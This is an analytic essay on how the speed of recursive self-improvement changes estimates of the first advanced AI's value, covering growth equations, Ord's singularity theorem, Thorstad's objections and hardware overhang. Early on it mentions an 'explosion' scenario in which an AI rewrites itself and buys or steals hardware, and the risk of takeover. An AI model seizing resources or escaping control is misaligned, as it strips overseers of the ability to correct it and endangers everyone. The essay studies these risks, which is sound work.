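# How the speed of recursive self-improvement changes estimates of what the first advanced AI is worth

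## What "the value of the first advanced AI" can mean

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. If the process runs fast enough, it produces an intelligence explosion, which is very fast, though not necessarily endless, growth in AI capability. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about whether one will happen. A narrower question is how much the speed of the process changes what the system that starts it is worth.

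Two people could agree that in 2030 some laboratory will finish the first AI able to do all of the laboratory's own research, yet disagree about what it is worth. One expects each improvement to be harder to find than the last, so the system saves some salaries, worth say $10 billion a year, and then levels off. The other expects it to do a century of research in a few years, and thinks a year of its work will soon be worth as much as the world economy produces now, which is more than $100 trillion. Their estimates for a single year differ by a factor of about ten thousand.

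Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, set out much the same disagreement as three scenarios, which differ in how much an AI gains by using its thinking to improve its own thinking. In the "fizzle", each further step takes exponentially more computing, and millions of artificial John von Neumanns achieve only a little more than one. Nobody has much reason to build them, since humans are cheaper. In the "combustion", AIs gradually take over the world's mental work, and the economy eventually doubles every month to every year, as the economist Robin Hanson forecast. No single AI contributes more than a tiny part of that growth. In the "explosion", one system rewrites its own software, buys or steals more hardware, and soon has molecular factories, all before anyone could have built a new chip plant. So the first system is worth less than it cost in the fizzle, a small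 share of a large total in the combustion, and close to everything in the explosion. Yudkowsky, who leans towards the explosion, warns that each scenario adds many assumptions of its own.

### Good's argument

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could do the same, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity would ever need to make.

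Good attached a condition that people often leave out when they quote him. The machine had to be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as quoted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

Good also put a high value on the machine, and opens the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed at a date (1978) and a cost for the machine, and judged it "cheap at the price". He allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave us with machines that are "merely fantastically useful" for looking things up, but he thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling exists.

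The argument gives a reason to expect a better machine, but not to expect a particular amount of improvement or a particular date. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, called the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the second increase is smaller than the first, the loop still runs, but its gains dwindle.

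Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that weak forms of recursive self-improvement already exist, since AI helps to write research code, analyze experiments and design chips. They say the dynamics of stronger forms are poorly understood. Self-improvement might stall if nobody can test new systems well and fast enough to tell which changes are improvements, or if each round needs far more resources than the one before.

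### Profit, welfare and the long-term future

To the company that builds it, the first advanced AI is worth the profit and power it brings, which don't necessarily grow with the size of the technical advance. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that an intelligence explosion in software alone would concentrate power in the owners of chips and algorithms. An explosion that also needs robots to build chip factories could go further, but it would spread power across the industrial base, so it could easily be worth less to the first developer.

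People now alive have other interests. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, mention much longer healthy lives and enough material abundance to give everyone a lifestyle that today's billionaires would envy. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, quantifies the gain from longer lives. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and 1,400 with it, because medicine holds everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If launching the system has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it still raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If the system adds only 20 years, the threshold falls to 33 percent.

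Bostrom calls this a person-affecting view because it counts only the interests of people who already exist. An impersonal view also counts all the generations that might exist later. On that view, a delay matters very little compared with extinction, which would destroy almost everything of value.

The three can come apart over a single system. Suppose a laboratory has one ready with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and twenty more years of safety work would cut the chance to 10 percent. (These numbers are invented, apart from Bostrom's 1,400 years and the count of 170,000 deaths a day.)

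- The developer wants to launch. In twenty years its rivals will have caught up and the profit will be gone.
- People now alive should narrowly want it to launch as well. Launching gives them 80 percent of 1,400 years, or 1,120. Over a twenty-year wait roughly 15 percent of them would die of ordinary causes, which brings the average down to about 1,090. A fifteen-year wait would tip the balance the other way.
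- For the long-term future, waiting wins easily. If civilization could last a billion years, twenty years is a rounding error, and ten percentage points of survival are worth a hundred million years.

The first advanced AI could even have positive value for some people and negative value for others. One danger MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is a takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence. The system would be immensely valuable to those humans but might be a catastrophe for nearly everyone else.

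### What would have happened anyway

The figures so far describe the world with the system in it. The system's contribution, or counterfactual value, is the difference between that world and the one without it.

Suppose the first system brings society $2 trillion of benefits a year over the next fifty years, $100 trillion in all, and a second team would have finished an equally good system six months later. Without the first team, society would still have had the benefits for 49 and a half of those years, so the first team's contribution is about $1 trillion, or one percent of the total. If the benefits grow before leveling off, the contribution is roughly six months of benefits at the final level, because the first team's work makes the benefits follow the same curve six months earlier.

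Getting the system six months sooner can still matter a great deal. If it led to medicine that ended ordinary deaths, those six months would save around 31 million people.

The same reasoning applies to research in general. *Superintelligence 29*, Katja Grace's summary of the last chapter of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, treats a discovery as making information arrive earlier. An earlier answer is worth little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy, but it may be worth a lot for questions about AI safety, which have to be answered before the system arrives. Grace also points out that a full accounting has to include "replaceability", meaning that whoever would have made the discovery later now does something else.

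Lasting differences are the exception to the six-month rule. The first team may keep control that the second team would have shared, or its system may be more or less safe. If the hurry to be first adds two percentage points to the chance of losing the whole $100 trillion, the expected loss is $2 trillion. That is twice the value of the earlier start, so the counterfactual value is negative even though the system will probably do enormous good. If the first team is more careful and its system instead lowers the chance of that loss by two points, the system is worth $3 trillion.

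A developer calculates this value differently. Without its own system it has nothing to sell, so it compares its whole profit with a baseline near zero. It can therefore have a strong private reason to race for benefits that society would mostly have received anyway.

### The five inputs

Any estimate of the first system's value needs assumptions about the speed and ceiling of improvement, hardware, the lead, and how to value outcomes. Many estimates leave one or two of these unstated.

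The speed of self-improvement depends on how much each cycle gains and how long it takes. Growth models express the gain with an exponent whose value determines whether progress speeds up or slows down. Yudkowsky illustrates the effect of cycle time with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. Because a few of the neutrons emerged late, the reaction doubled every two minutes, and the team shut it down after 28 minutes. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

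Forethought applies both parts of speed, and the ceiling, to AI by splitting the loop into three. The last column shows how many times effective compute could grow tenfold before reaching physical limits. Effective compute is computing power with better algorithms counted as if they were extra chips.

| What AI improves | Main delay in each round | Chance that progress accelerates | Tenfold increases available |
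|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About 12 |
| Chip technology | Many months to print new chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About 5, using energy captured on Earth |

Forethought describes these numbers as very rough, and the odds don't account for regulation, war or other human obstacles. Still, it is hard to give a single answer, because the quickest loop is also the least likely to accelerate.

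A high ceiling allows more total progress and gives progress more time to accelerate. Genewein and colleagues note that in finite systems, friction normally turns runaway growth into an S-shaped curve well before it reaches infinity. Nobody yet knows at what point growth in AI research would start to level off.

A shortage of chips can hold back the experiments that AI researchers need to run, however fast they think. But a large stock of existing chips (a hardware overhang) would let a developer run many copies of a new system the day it is finished.

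The lead is the time by which the first developer is ahead of the next, and its value depends on how fast capability grows. If capability doubles every two years, a six-month lead makes the first developer's AI 19 percent more capable than the next developer's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable.

More speed does not always mean more value. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 with people awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Inventions would arrive at the same times, but people would make much worse decisions about how to use them.

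### Expected value, discounting and utility

The fifth input, how to value outcomes, requires three terms that one example can illustrate. Suppose a system has a 10 percent chance of bringing in $1,000 billion and a 90 percent chance of bringing in $10 billion.

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Here it is $100 billion plus $9 billion, or $109 billion. Nearly all of it comes from the unlikely outcome, which is typical of estimates in this field. People who agree about everything else can therefore reach very different estimates if they disagree slightly about the odds of an explosion.

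Discounting means counting a benefit for less the later it arrives. At 3 percent a year, a dollar received in ten years counts for about 74 cents today, so the $109 billion would count for about $81 billion if it arrived then. The effect is much larger over centuries. If the same rate is applied to Bostrom's comparison, assuming a constant yearly risk of death on each side, the 1,400 years count for about 33 and the 40 years for about 18. The tolerable risk of killing everyone then drops from 97 percent to about 44 percent.

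Utility measures how much good an outcome does, which may not be proportional to its value in money. Suppose every tenfold increase in money adds the same amount of good, so that $10 billion counts as one unit and $1,000 billion as three. The gamble is then worth 1.2 units on average, the same as a guaranteed $16 billion. With other measures, utility levels off more sharply as money increases, and bounded utility approaches a maximum however good the outcome becomes.

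The value can be negative under any of these definitions. In the earlier example, which uses a plain sum in dollars, moving two percentage points of probability from the likely $10 billion outcome to a disaster that costs $10,000 billion changes the expected value from $109 billion to minus $91 billion. A faster explosion could increase both the gains from success and the cost of a disaster, so speed alone does not determine whether the expected value is positive or negative. For Yudkowsky, whether an AI that gains great power is good depends strictly on its goals.

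## Growth models of self-improvement

The simplest model of the improvement loop ties the speed of AI progress to the level AI has already reached. Write A for capability, measured on some scale, and suppose that

dA/dt = kA^p.

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, k sets the initial pace, and the growth exponent p determines how the pace changes as A rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1). If p is below 1, that rate falls as capability rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is exactly 1, the rate stays constant and A grows exponentially. If p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. A then becomes infinite at a particular time, which is called a finite-time singularity. The three cases correspond loosely to Yudkowsky's fizzle,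 combustion and explosion.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.5 a year, so that capability initially grows at 50 percent a year whatever p is.

| Years | p = 0.9 | p = 1 | p = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | 12 | 18 |
| 10 | 58 | 148 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 269 | 1,808 | about 1 million |
| 19 | 795 | about 13,000 | about 10 trillion |
| 20 | 1,024 | about 22,000 | infinite |

If the first system's value is assumed to be proportional to A in year 20, a shift of a tenth in p can change the estimate from a number in the thousands to infinity, and nobody knows p that precisely.

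Any exponent p above 1 produces a singularity in finite time. With these starting values, it comes after 1/(0.5 × (p − 1)) years, which is 2 years if p is 2 and 200 years if p is 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) noted in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that the singularity moves further into the future as p approaches 1, but disappears only when p reaches 1.

### Where p comes from

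Nobody can observe p directly. Most recent work derives it from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, and which the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out for the case of AI:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress only about 1.5 times. The exponent β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes the growth rate fall as technology improves. If β is 0.5, the growth rate falls by about 30 percent each time A doubles. In Jones's account, technology has kept growing exponentially only because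 the population has grown too.

AI changes this because better software amounts to more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the research work it does per unit of computing, and let C be a fixed stock of computing. If AI does all the research, then L = CA, and substituting gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

Since δC^λ is a constant, this is the power law again, with p = 1 + λ − β, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, p is 1.1, the column of the table that ends in infinity. Doubling efficiency then doubles the AI workforce and speeds up research by about 52 percent, but new ideas also become harder to find, which offsets most of that gain and leaves the growth rate 7 percent higher. If β is 0.7 instead, p is 0.9.

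Researchers who try to measure the loop usually express the same condition through the returns to research, r, which is how many times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. In Jones's equation, r = λ/β, because A can grow at a steady rate only if L^λ grows as fast as A^β, which means that β times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of L. If r is above 1, a doubling of research input more than doubles the AI workforce, which is more than enough for the next doubling of research input. So r > 1, λ > β and p > 1 are equivalent. The exact relation is p = 1 + β(r − 1), which follows from a result in Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

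Ord writes r for the exponent p, while Tom Davidson and others at Forethought write r for λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because each exceeds 1 exactly when the other does. If λ/β is 1.2 and β is 0.5, then p is 1.1 and the worked example reaches infinity in 20 years, but a reader who took 1.2 for the exponent would get 10. The pace also depends on β. If β is 0.25, the same λ/β gives a p of 1.05 and a wait of 40 years. Published estimates of λ/β fall on both sides of 1.

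Ord notes that L = CA assumes AI supplies all the labour. It also treats progress as an increase in the number of AI researchers, with no change in their intelligence. Ord calls this a labour explosion and regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AIs could also work on becoming more intelligent.

It might also be too generous because a thousand copies of one AI may not be worth a thousand different people. One commenter on *rebooting the singularity*, a forum post by cdkg about a paper written with Davidson, objected that every new researcher brings different ideas and training, while every AI is an identical clone. The reply was that copies can retrain and develop new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to hire weaker and weaker candidates. The commenter granted that a few copies might help in proportion to their number, but thought that a company staffed entirely by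 copies of a single engineer would suffer from groupthink and have the same blind spots everywhere. Copies that duplicate one another's work lower λ in the equation, and every tenth off λ takes a tenth off p.

### Solomonoff and Moravec

Decades earlier, computer scientists had derived infinite growth from a different argument. Suppose that human researchers double the speed of computers every four years, and that AIs running on those computers then take over the research. When speed doubles, the AIs also work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes two years, then one year, then six months. Including the first four-year doubling, the infinite series of doublings takes eight years in total.

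This is a simplified form of the model in Solomonoff (1985), *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In the full version, humans keep working and the machines cost money. Each year, the combined community of human and artificial computer scientists grows by society's spending on AI multiplied by the computing power a dollar buys. Computing power per dollar improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community. If yearly spending is enough to buy the equivalent of the whole human community at the starting price, the community becomes infinite after 4.62 years. This takes 11.11 years with a tenth of that spending and 21.51 years with a hundredth, so a hundredfold cut in the budget delays the singularity by only 17 years. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" and settled for a hundredfold increase over the eleven years of the middle case.

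The model's weakness is that it has no β, so a constant number of computer scientists can keep halving the price of computing every four years forever, however many improvements they have already found.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that computing power grows exponentially with the world's knowledge. He judged this "surely too optimistic" and weakened it step by step to see when the singularity would disappear. The model still produced a singularity when computing power grew only as the square of knowledge, which would happen if the power of each computer and the number of computers both grew in proportion to knowledge. When total computing power grew only in proportion to knowledge, the result was ordinary exponential growth.

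The power law jumps straight from exponential growth at p = 1 to a singularity, but in 2003 Moravec examined growth between the two. In the equation dx/dt = x(1 + log x), the rate of growth rises slightly faster than in proportion to x. Starting from 1, x is about 6 after one unit of time, about 600 after two and about 200 million after three, yet it stays finite at every date. Growth can therefore be far faster than exponential without ever reaching infinity, although squaring the term in brackets produces a singularity. Ord reports that Ray Kurzweil, the writer most associated with the word "singularity", preferred this middle form, since it was hard to see how anyone could get infinite knowledge "from a finite world".

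### Ord's singularity theorem

All these equations are continuous, as if every gain fed back into research at once. In practice a laboratory trains a model, uses it to help build the next one, and has to wait for that one to finish. Ord rebuilt the model with separate rounds. Round n adds an amount ΔA_n to capability and takes a time T_n, the generation time, a term that also appears in the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. The theorem is that capability reaches infinity by a finite date if and only if

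- the generation times T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA_1 + ΔA_2 + ΔA_3 + … add up to infinity.

This follows because, if the times have a finite total and the gains have an infinite total, infinitely many rounds finish within that finite time and together raise A past every finite level. If the times instead add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total.

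A singularity requires the rounds to take a finite total time and A to grow without limit, and Ord uses two extreme cases to show that neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and then to a number with 620 digits. There is still no singularity, because the round times shrink too slowly for their total to have a limit. A thousand rounds take about 7.5 years, and a million take about 14. In the second case, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity after about 100 years.

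If every round of self-improvement takes at least a week, at most 52 fit into a year, and a singularity is impossible however large the gains. Even the rule that each round adds A², which gives infinity in the continuous model, then gives only double-exponential growth, so p > 1 is no longer enough for a singularity. With such rounds, Ord considers the default to be growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite, which was a mathematical curiosity in Moravec's equations.

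Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time that each round of self-improvement takes. Redesigning the machines that print advanced chips takes decades, improving a model's main training run takes months, and rewriting the software around a model can take seconds. But the faster kinds of improvement change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and would probably run out if nothing else changed.

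An invented example shows how much the minimum length of a round matters. Suppose the first round takes 26 weeks, and every round raises capability by 10 percent and takes 10 percent less time than the last. Capability initially grows at 21 percent a year. With no minimum, infinitely many rounds finish within five years. With a minimum of one week, the path is the same for the first 31 rounds, which take 4.8 years and leave capability at 19 times its starting level. After that, capability grows 142-fold a year until something else stops it. But if rounds can never take less than three months, roughly the time Forethought allows for training a new model, growth levels off at 46 percent a year. The difference between 46 percent and 142-fold matters much more to an estimate of what an early system is worth than whether the idealized curve has a singularity.

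Bigger gains don't automatically shorten the wait, as the research roadmap *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also notes. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats the explosion as a random process, so its model gives a spread of possible dates even when a singularity occurs.

### Two more conditions

The formula L = CA also presumes that AI can already do every part of AI research. Tadepalli drops this assumption. Research consists of many tasks, AI can do some share of them, and people have to do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so that a surplus of one cannot fully make up for a shortage of another. A software-only explosion then has to satisfy two inequalities:

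λη/β > 1 and λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1.

When the level of technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks by μ percent. The number σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one task can substitute for another. If η is 1, the left-hand inequality is the familiar r > 1. The right-hand inequality is new and concerns how fast AI takes over the remaining tasks.

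If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. Suppose AI does 90 percent of the tasks instantly and for free. With σ at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the human staff can concentrate on the last tenth and produce at most about 370 times as much research as before. Growth slows as research approaches that limit. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks with no additional AI workers. Unlike the older models, this one allows an explosion even if AI never manages every task, as long as the human share shrinks fast enough. The model counts only the computing that runs the AI researchers, not what they would need for experiments and training.

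*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) describes the loop with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. The number compares how much a small improvement in AI raises later research productivity with how quickly research gets harder. Small gains grow from cycle to cycle if it is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In Jones's equation this ratio is λ/β, the same as r, but Burtsev multiplies it by the fraction of each gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next model. If r is 1.2 and a fifth of every gain is lost in those steps, the reproduction number is 0.96 and the loop is no longer self-amplifying.

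In Burtsev's basic model, more staff and more chips speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Very fast progress therefore doesn't prove that the loop amplifies itself, and a loop that has just crossed the threshold can look ordinary. The length of the cycle also limits how fast gains can grow. However much work goes into each cycle, a small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number per cycle, so a reproduction number of 2 and a six-month cycle allow at most a fourfold increase per year.

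The model also allows for several laboratories that learn from each other. If two laboratories would each have a reproduction number of 0.7 alone, but each gains 0.4 from the other's improvements, together they reach 1.1. Neither could start an explosion alone, so it would be a mistake to credit the explosion entirely to whichever laboratory finished its system first.

### Thorstad's case against fast growth

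In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that machines might come close to human intelligence. He disputes the further claim that the intelligence of self-improving AI will keep growing exponentially or faster until it exceeds that of people by orders of magnitude. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and points out that similar extrapolations have done badly. A well-known 1960 paper fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it would be infinite by 2026. Growth slowed soon afterwards, and the population was a little over eight billion when 2026 began.

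One reason for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Thorstad also cites Moore's law, the doubling of transistor counts every two years. It held from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry kept adding money and people to make up for an eighteen-fold fall in research productivity. On this view, replacing the people with AIs won't help, because the problems are hard no matter who works on them.

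Modellers already include this effect as β, and Thorstad acknowledges that some do. An intelligence explosion then depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, and Moore's law looks favourable by that standard. Over those 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, which corresponds to an r of roughly 5, far above the threshold of 1. Chips may have had unusually high returns to research, and returns like the drug industry's would make an intelligence explosion seem unlikely. But falling research productivity can't settle the matter by itself, because it is compatible with an r above or below 1.

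Thorstad's next reason is bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up and the rest cannot, the whole gets at most ten times faster. This is a special case of Tadepalli's model, in which σ is zero. The limit rises if AI takes over more of the slow part. If only one percent remains, the limit is a hundred. The objection is strongest for work that is hard to speed up, such as mining, construction and power generation, which Thorstad lists among the obstacles to better hardware. An explosion in software alone would avoid most of these obstacles, but it would be limited to existing chips.

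Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best chips rose 33 million-fold, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought roughly linear gains. Ord answers part of this argument well by pointing out that chess and Go ratings are logarithmic, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Whether growth is linear or exponential depends on the scale, but a true singularity appears on either scale, because the logarithm of a quantity that goes to infinity also goes to infinity.

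Thorstad challenged the other side to name a plausible metric that grows exponentially, and the claim that nobody had done so is now out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that models can complete, and Tadepalli reports that this time has been doubling every four to seven months. The worry behind the challenge is harder to dismiss, since Ord notes that this measure could go to infinity if an AI simply stopped making mistakes on one kind of task, which wouldn't make it good at designing a better AI.

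Thorstad is most convincing on the philosophical arguments for an explosion. Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by arguing that a modest difference in ability allowed Alan Turing to invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Some of Bostrom's reasons for expecting AI to be easy to improve, such as the possibility of training it on a larger library, likewise make some gains believable but provide no evidence that the gains would continue for long.

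Ord's mathematics supports the general point, because the conditions for a singularity concern the whole future path, and measurements over a limited range cannot show that they hold. Such measurements cannot rule out a singularity either, so Thorstad's confidence that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial" must rest mostly on the low starting probability.

Davidson and cdkg respond by separating a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. In Ord's example, if AI made research ten times faster, there would be a decade of progress every year even if the speed-up never increased. Most of Thorstad's objections do not address that possibility.

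### Where the models stop working

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to become literally infinite. Solomonoff had already written that such infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, compares them to the singularities in theories of gravity, which mark the limits of a theory without making it useless elsewhere. Some economists are stricter and accept a model only if knowledge neither becomes infinite at a finite future date nor starts from zero at a finite past date. The first condition excludes exponents above 1 and the second excludes exponents below 1, so only exponential growth meets both. Sandberg objects that an abstract model can fit for a while without holding forever.

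Growth must stop eventually, but the possible ceilings differ enormously in height. The ultimate physical limits are very far off. Sandberg mentions one under which a one-kilogram object a metre in size can hold about 10^43 bits of information. Expansion into space cannot sustain exponential growth either, because the volume reachable at the speed of light grows only with the cube of time. Ord lists several ceilings that AI might reach much sooner. The best possible neural network may fall well short of the best possible algorithm, and the best silicon chip well short of what physics permits. Training data may lack whole areas of knowledge, or the first self-improving AI may have a flaw that stalls its successors. Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments and could not predict a chaotic system for long.

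Burtsev's model describes how amplification might end by itself. As AI approaches the limit of a research paradigm, further gains get so hard that the reproduction number drops below 1 and amplification stops, unless a breakthrough moves the limit.

A ceiling on capability changes the conclusion of the worked example. Suppose capability can rise at most about a million-fold, and each curve holds until it reaches that limit. Capability reaches the ceiling after 15 years with p = 1.1, 28 years with p = 1, and 60 years with p = 0.9. The fastest and slowest curves now differ by 45 years in when they reach the same level, instead of one becoming infinite while the other stays finite. The value of the first system then depends on how high the ceiling is and how much it is worth to reach it early, and the power law can't be used to estimate either.

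Models of this kind are good for working out what follows from an assumption. Ord's theorem, for instance, would hold in any world where AI improves in rounds. The models are much worse at predicting which curve we are on, because the curves look alike at first. In the worked example the three values after five years were 9, 12 and 18, and measurements of AI capability are rough enough to obscure that difference. Rising growth rates would not show which curve we are on either. If capability grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, and the rate kept climbing by ten points a month, capability would follow the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would grow more than a thousandfold in a year but stay finite at every date, although many readers of the economic literature would see a singularity coming after the first three months. Ord suggests also tracking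 how long each round takes, and thinks it may be good policy to make the leading laboratories report their generation times.

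## How hardware limits change the value of an early system

"Hardware-limited" can describe either when AI arrives or what happens afterwards. In the first sense, nobody can build an AI that does its own research until there are enough cheap chips. In the second, the AI exists, but a shortage of chips limits how many copies can run and how quickly they can improve it. Either limit can occur without the other. A laboratory might wait years for a cluster big enough to train the system, then be able to run a hundred thousand copies on that same cluster. Another might have plenty of chips but wait years for the right idea, and then need months of experiments for each further improvement.

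The second sense usually matters more to the first system's estimated value, because it determines how much the system can do in its first few years. The first sense matters mainly through competition. If everyone is waiting for the same chips, several developers may finish at about the same time, and each adds less.

### Early and gradual, or late and sudden

*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) connected the two senses. It started from a forecast that Moravec, Solomonoff and the writer Vernor Vinge had made in different versions: computers more powerful than the human brain would become cheap within a few decades, and the software for human-level AI would probably follow within another two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

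Critics usually attack the step from hardware to software. Sandberg (2010) summarized the argument in *Why early singularities are softer* and granted that the critics had a point, since hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, with no comparable gain in machine intelligence. Progress in AI may depend on a series of rare ideas, each building on the last. If so, a bigger workforce wouldn't help much, because 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

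Shulman and Sandberg then asked what each view implies about speed.

1. More hardware makes an AI more powerful, since it can run faster, think harder or exist in more copies.
2. If hardware is the constraint, researchers will build the first human-level AI as soon as they can afford to run one. It will take up nearly all of the largest machine they can get, with little left over for a second copy. An intelligence explosion can then go only as fast as the supply of hardware grows.
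3. If software is the constraint, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find them, the same budget will pay for many copies, and the explosion can be sudden.

The third step describes a hardware overhang, which grows quickly the longer the software is delayed. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, and the software arrives 20 years after the hardware to run one copy became affordable, the budget that would have paid for one copy pays for about 1,000. After 40 years, it pays for about a million.

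People who are optimistic about software should expect an early transition that begins at the pace of hardware, while pessimists should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a transition that is late but smooth. This makes the distance of AI less reassuring, because a breakthrough after decades of disappointment would catch most societies unprepared, with little time to make the AIs safe and a large reward for whoever moved first. Sandberg raised the possibility of deliberately slowing hardware progress, but doubted that anyone would want to.

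### What a cluster full of copies is worth

Whether the first system is worth anything can depend on how many copies can run. If one copy does work worth $200,000 a year and the cluster costs $1 billion a year to run, it must run 5,000 copies to break even.

| Copies the cluster can run | Value of their work per year | After paying for the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $200 million | −$800 million |
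| 5,000 | $1 billion | 0 |
| 100,000 | $20 billion | $19 billion |
| 1 million | $200 billion | $199 billion |

The software is equally capable in every row. With 1,000 copies, it would be cheaper to hire people.

The bottom row is too high, because a million new workers would drive down the price of whatever they do. But with a million copies, the cluster costs only $1,000 a year per copy, so the developer would still make $1 billion if the price fell by 99 percent. Customers would then get most of the benefit. If the developer rents its chips, their owner might also want a larger share.

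The hardware a leading developer uses for training gives a rough estimate of how many copies of a model it could run today. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training compute of any notable model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 calculations. If training took 100 days, the cluster did about 10^20 calculations a second. Suppose a copy of the finished model uses a trillion parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word), at two calculations per parameter, and produces 50 tokens a second. Each copy then needs 10^14 calculations a second, so the cluster could run about a million copies. Chips tend to run models less efficiently than they train them. At a tenth of the efficiency, the cluster could run about 100,000 copies.

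Only the training figure is estimated from data. The rest are round guesses, so the true number could easily be ten times higher or lower. Even so, 100,000 copies would comfortably cover the cost. If the cluster costs $5 billion a year instead of $1 billion, it breaks even at 25,000 copies. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* similarly predicts that, soon after AI can do all of AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers.

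### How the 2010 argument has held up

In their second step, Shulman and Sandberg assume that a developer able to create the first human-level AI has barely enough computing power to run it. But training a large modern model takes far more computing than running one copy of it. Even if the size of the training cluster determines when the AI arrives, the developer can run many copies as soon as training ends. An early transition could therefore be sudden too.

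Some of this hardware will be hard to free up. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, so developers don't have large stocks of idle chips. Chips that can be diverted from other work still count as an overhang under the definition in AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, but a developer that diverts them has to turn away paying customers.

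The chips that run a new system can already run earlier models, so the new system adds only the difference between its work and theirs. Suppose a copy of the new model does work worth $200,000 a year, a copy of the previous model did work worth $150,000, and prices don't change. A million copies of the new model then add $50 billion a year rather than $200 billion. If each model is only a little better than the last, a large stock of chips need not produce a sudden jump in value.

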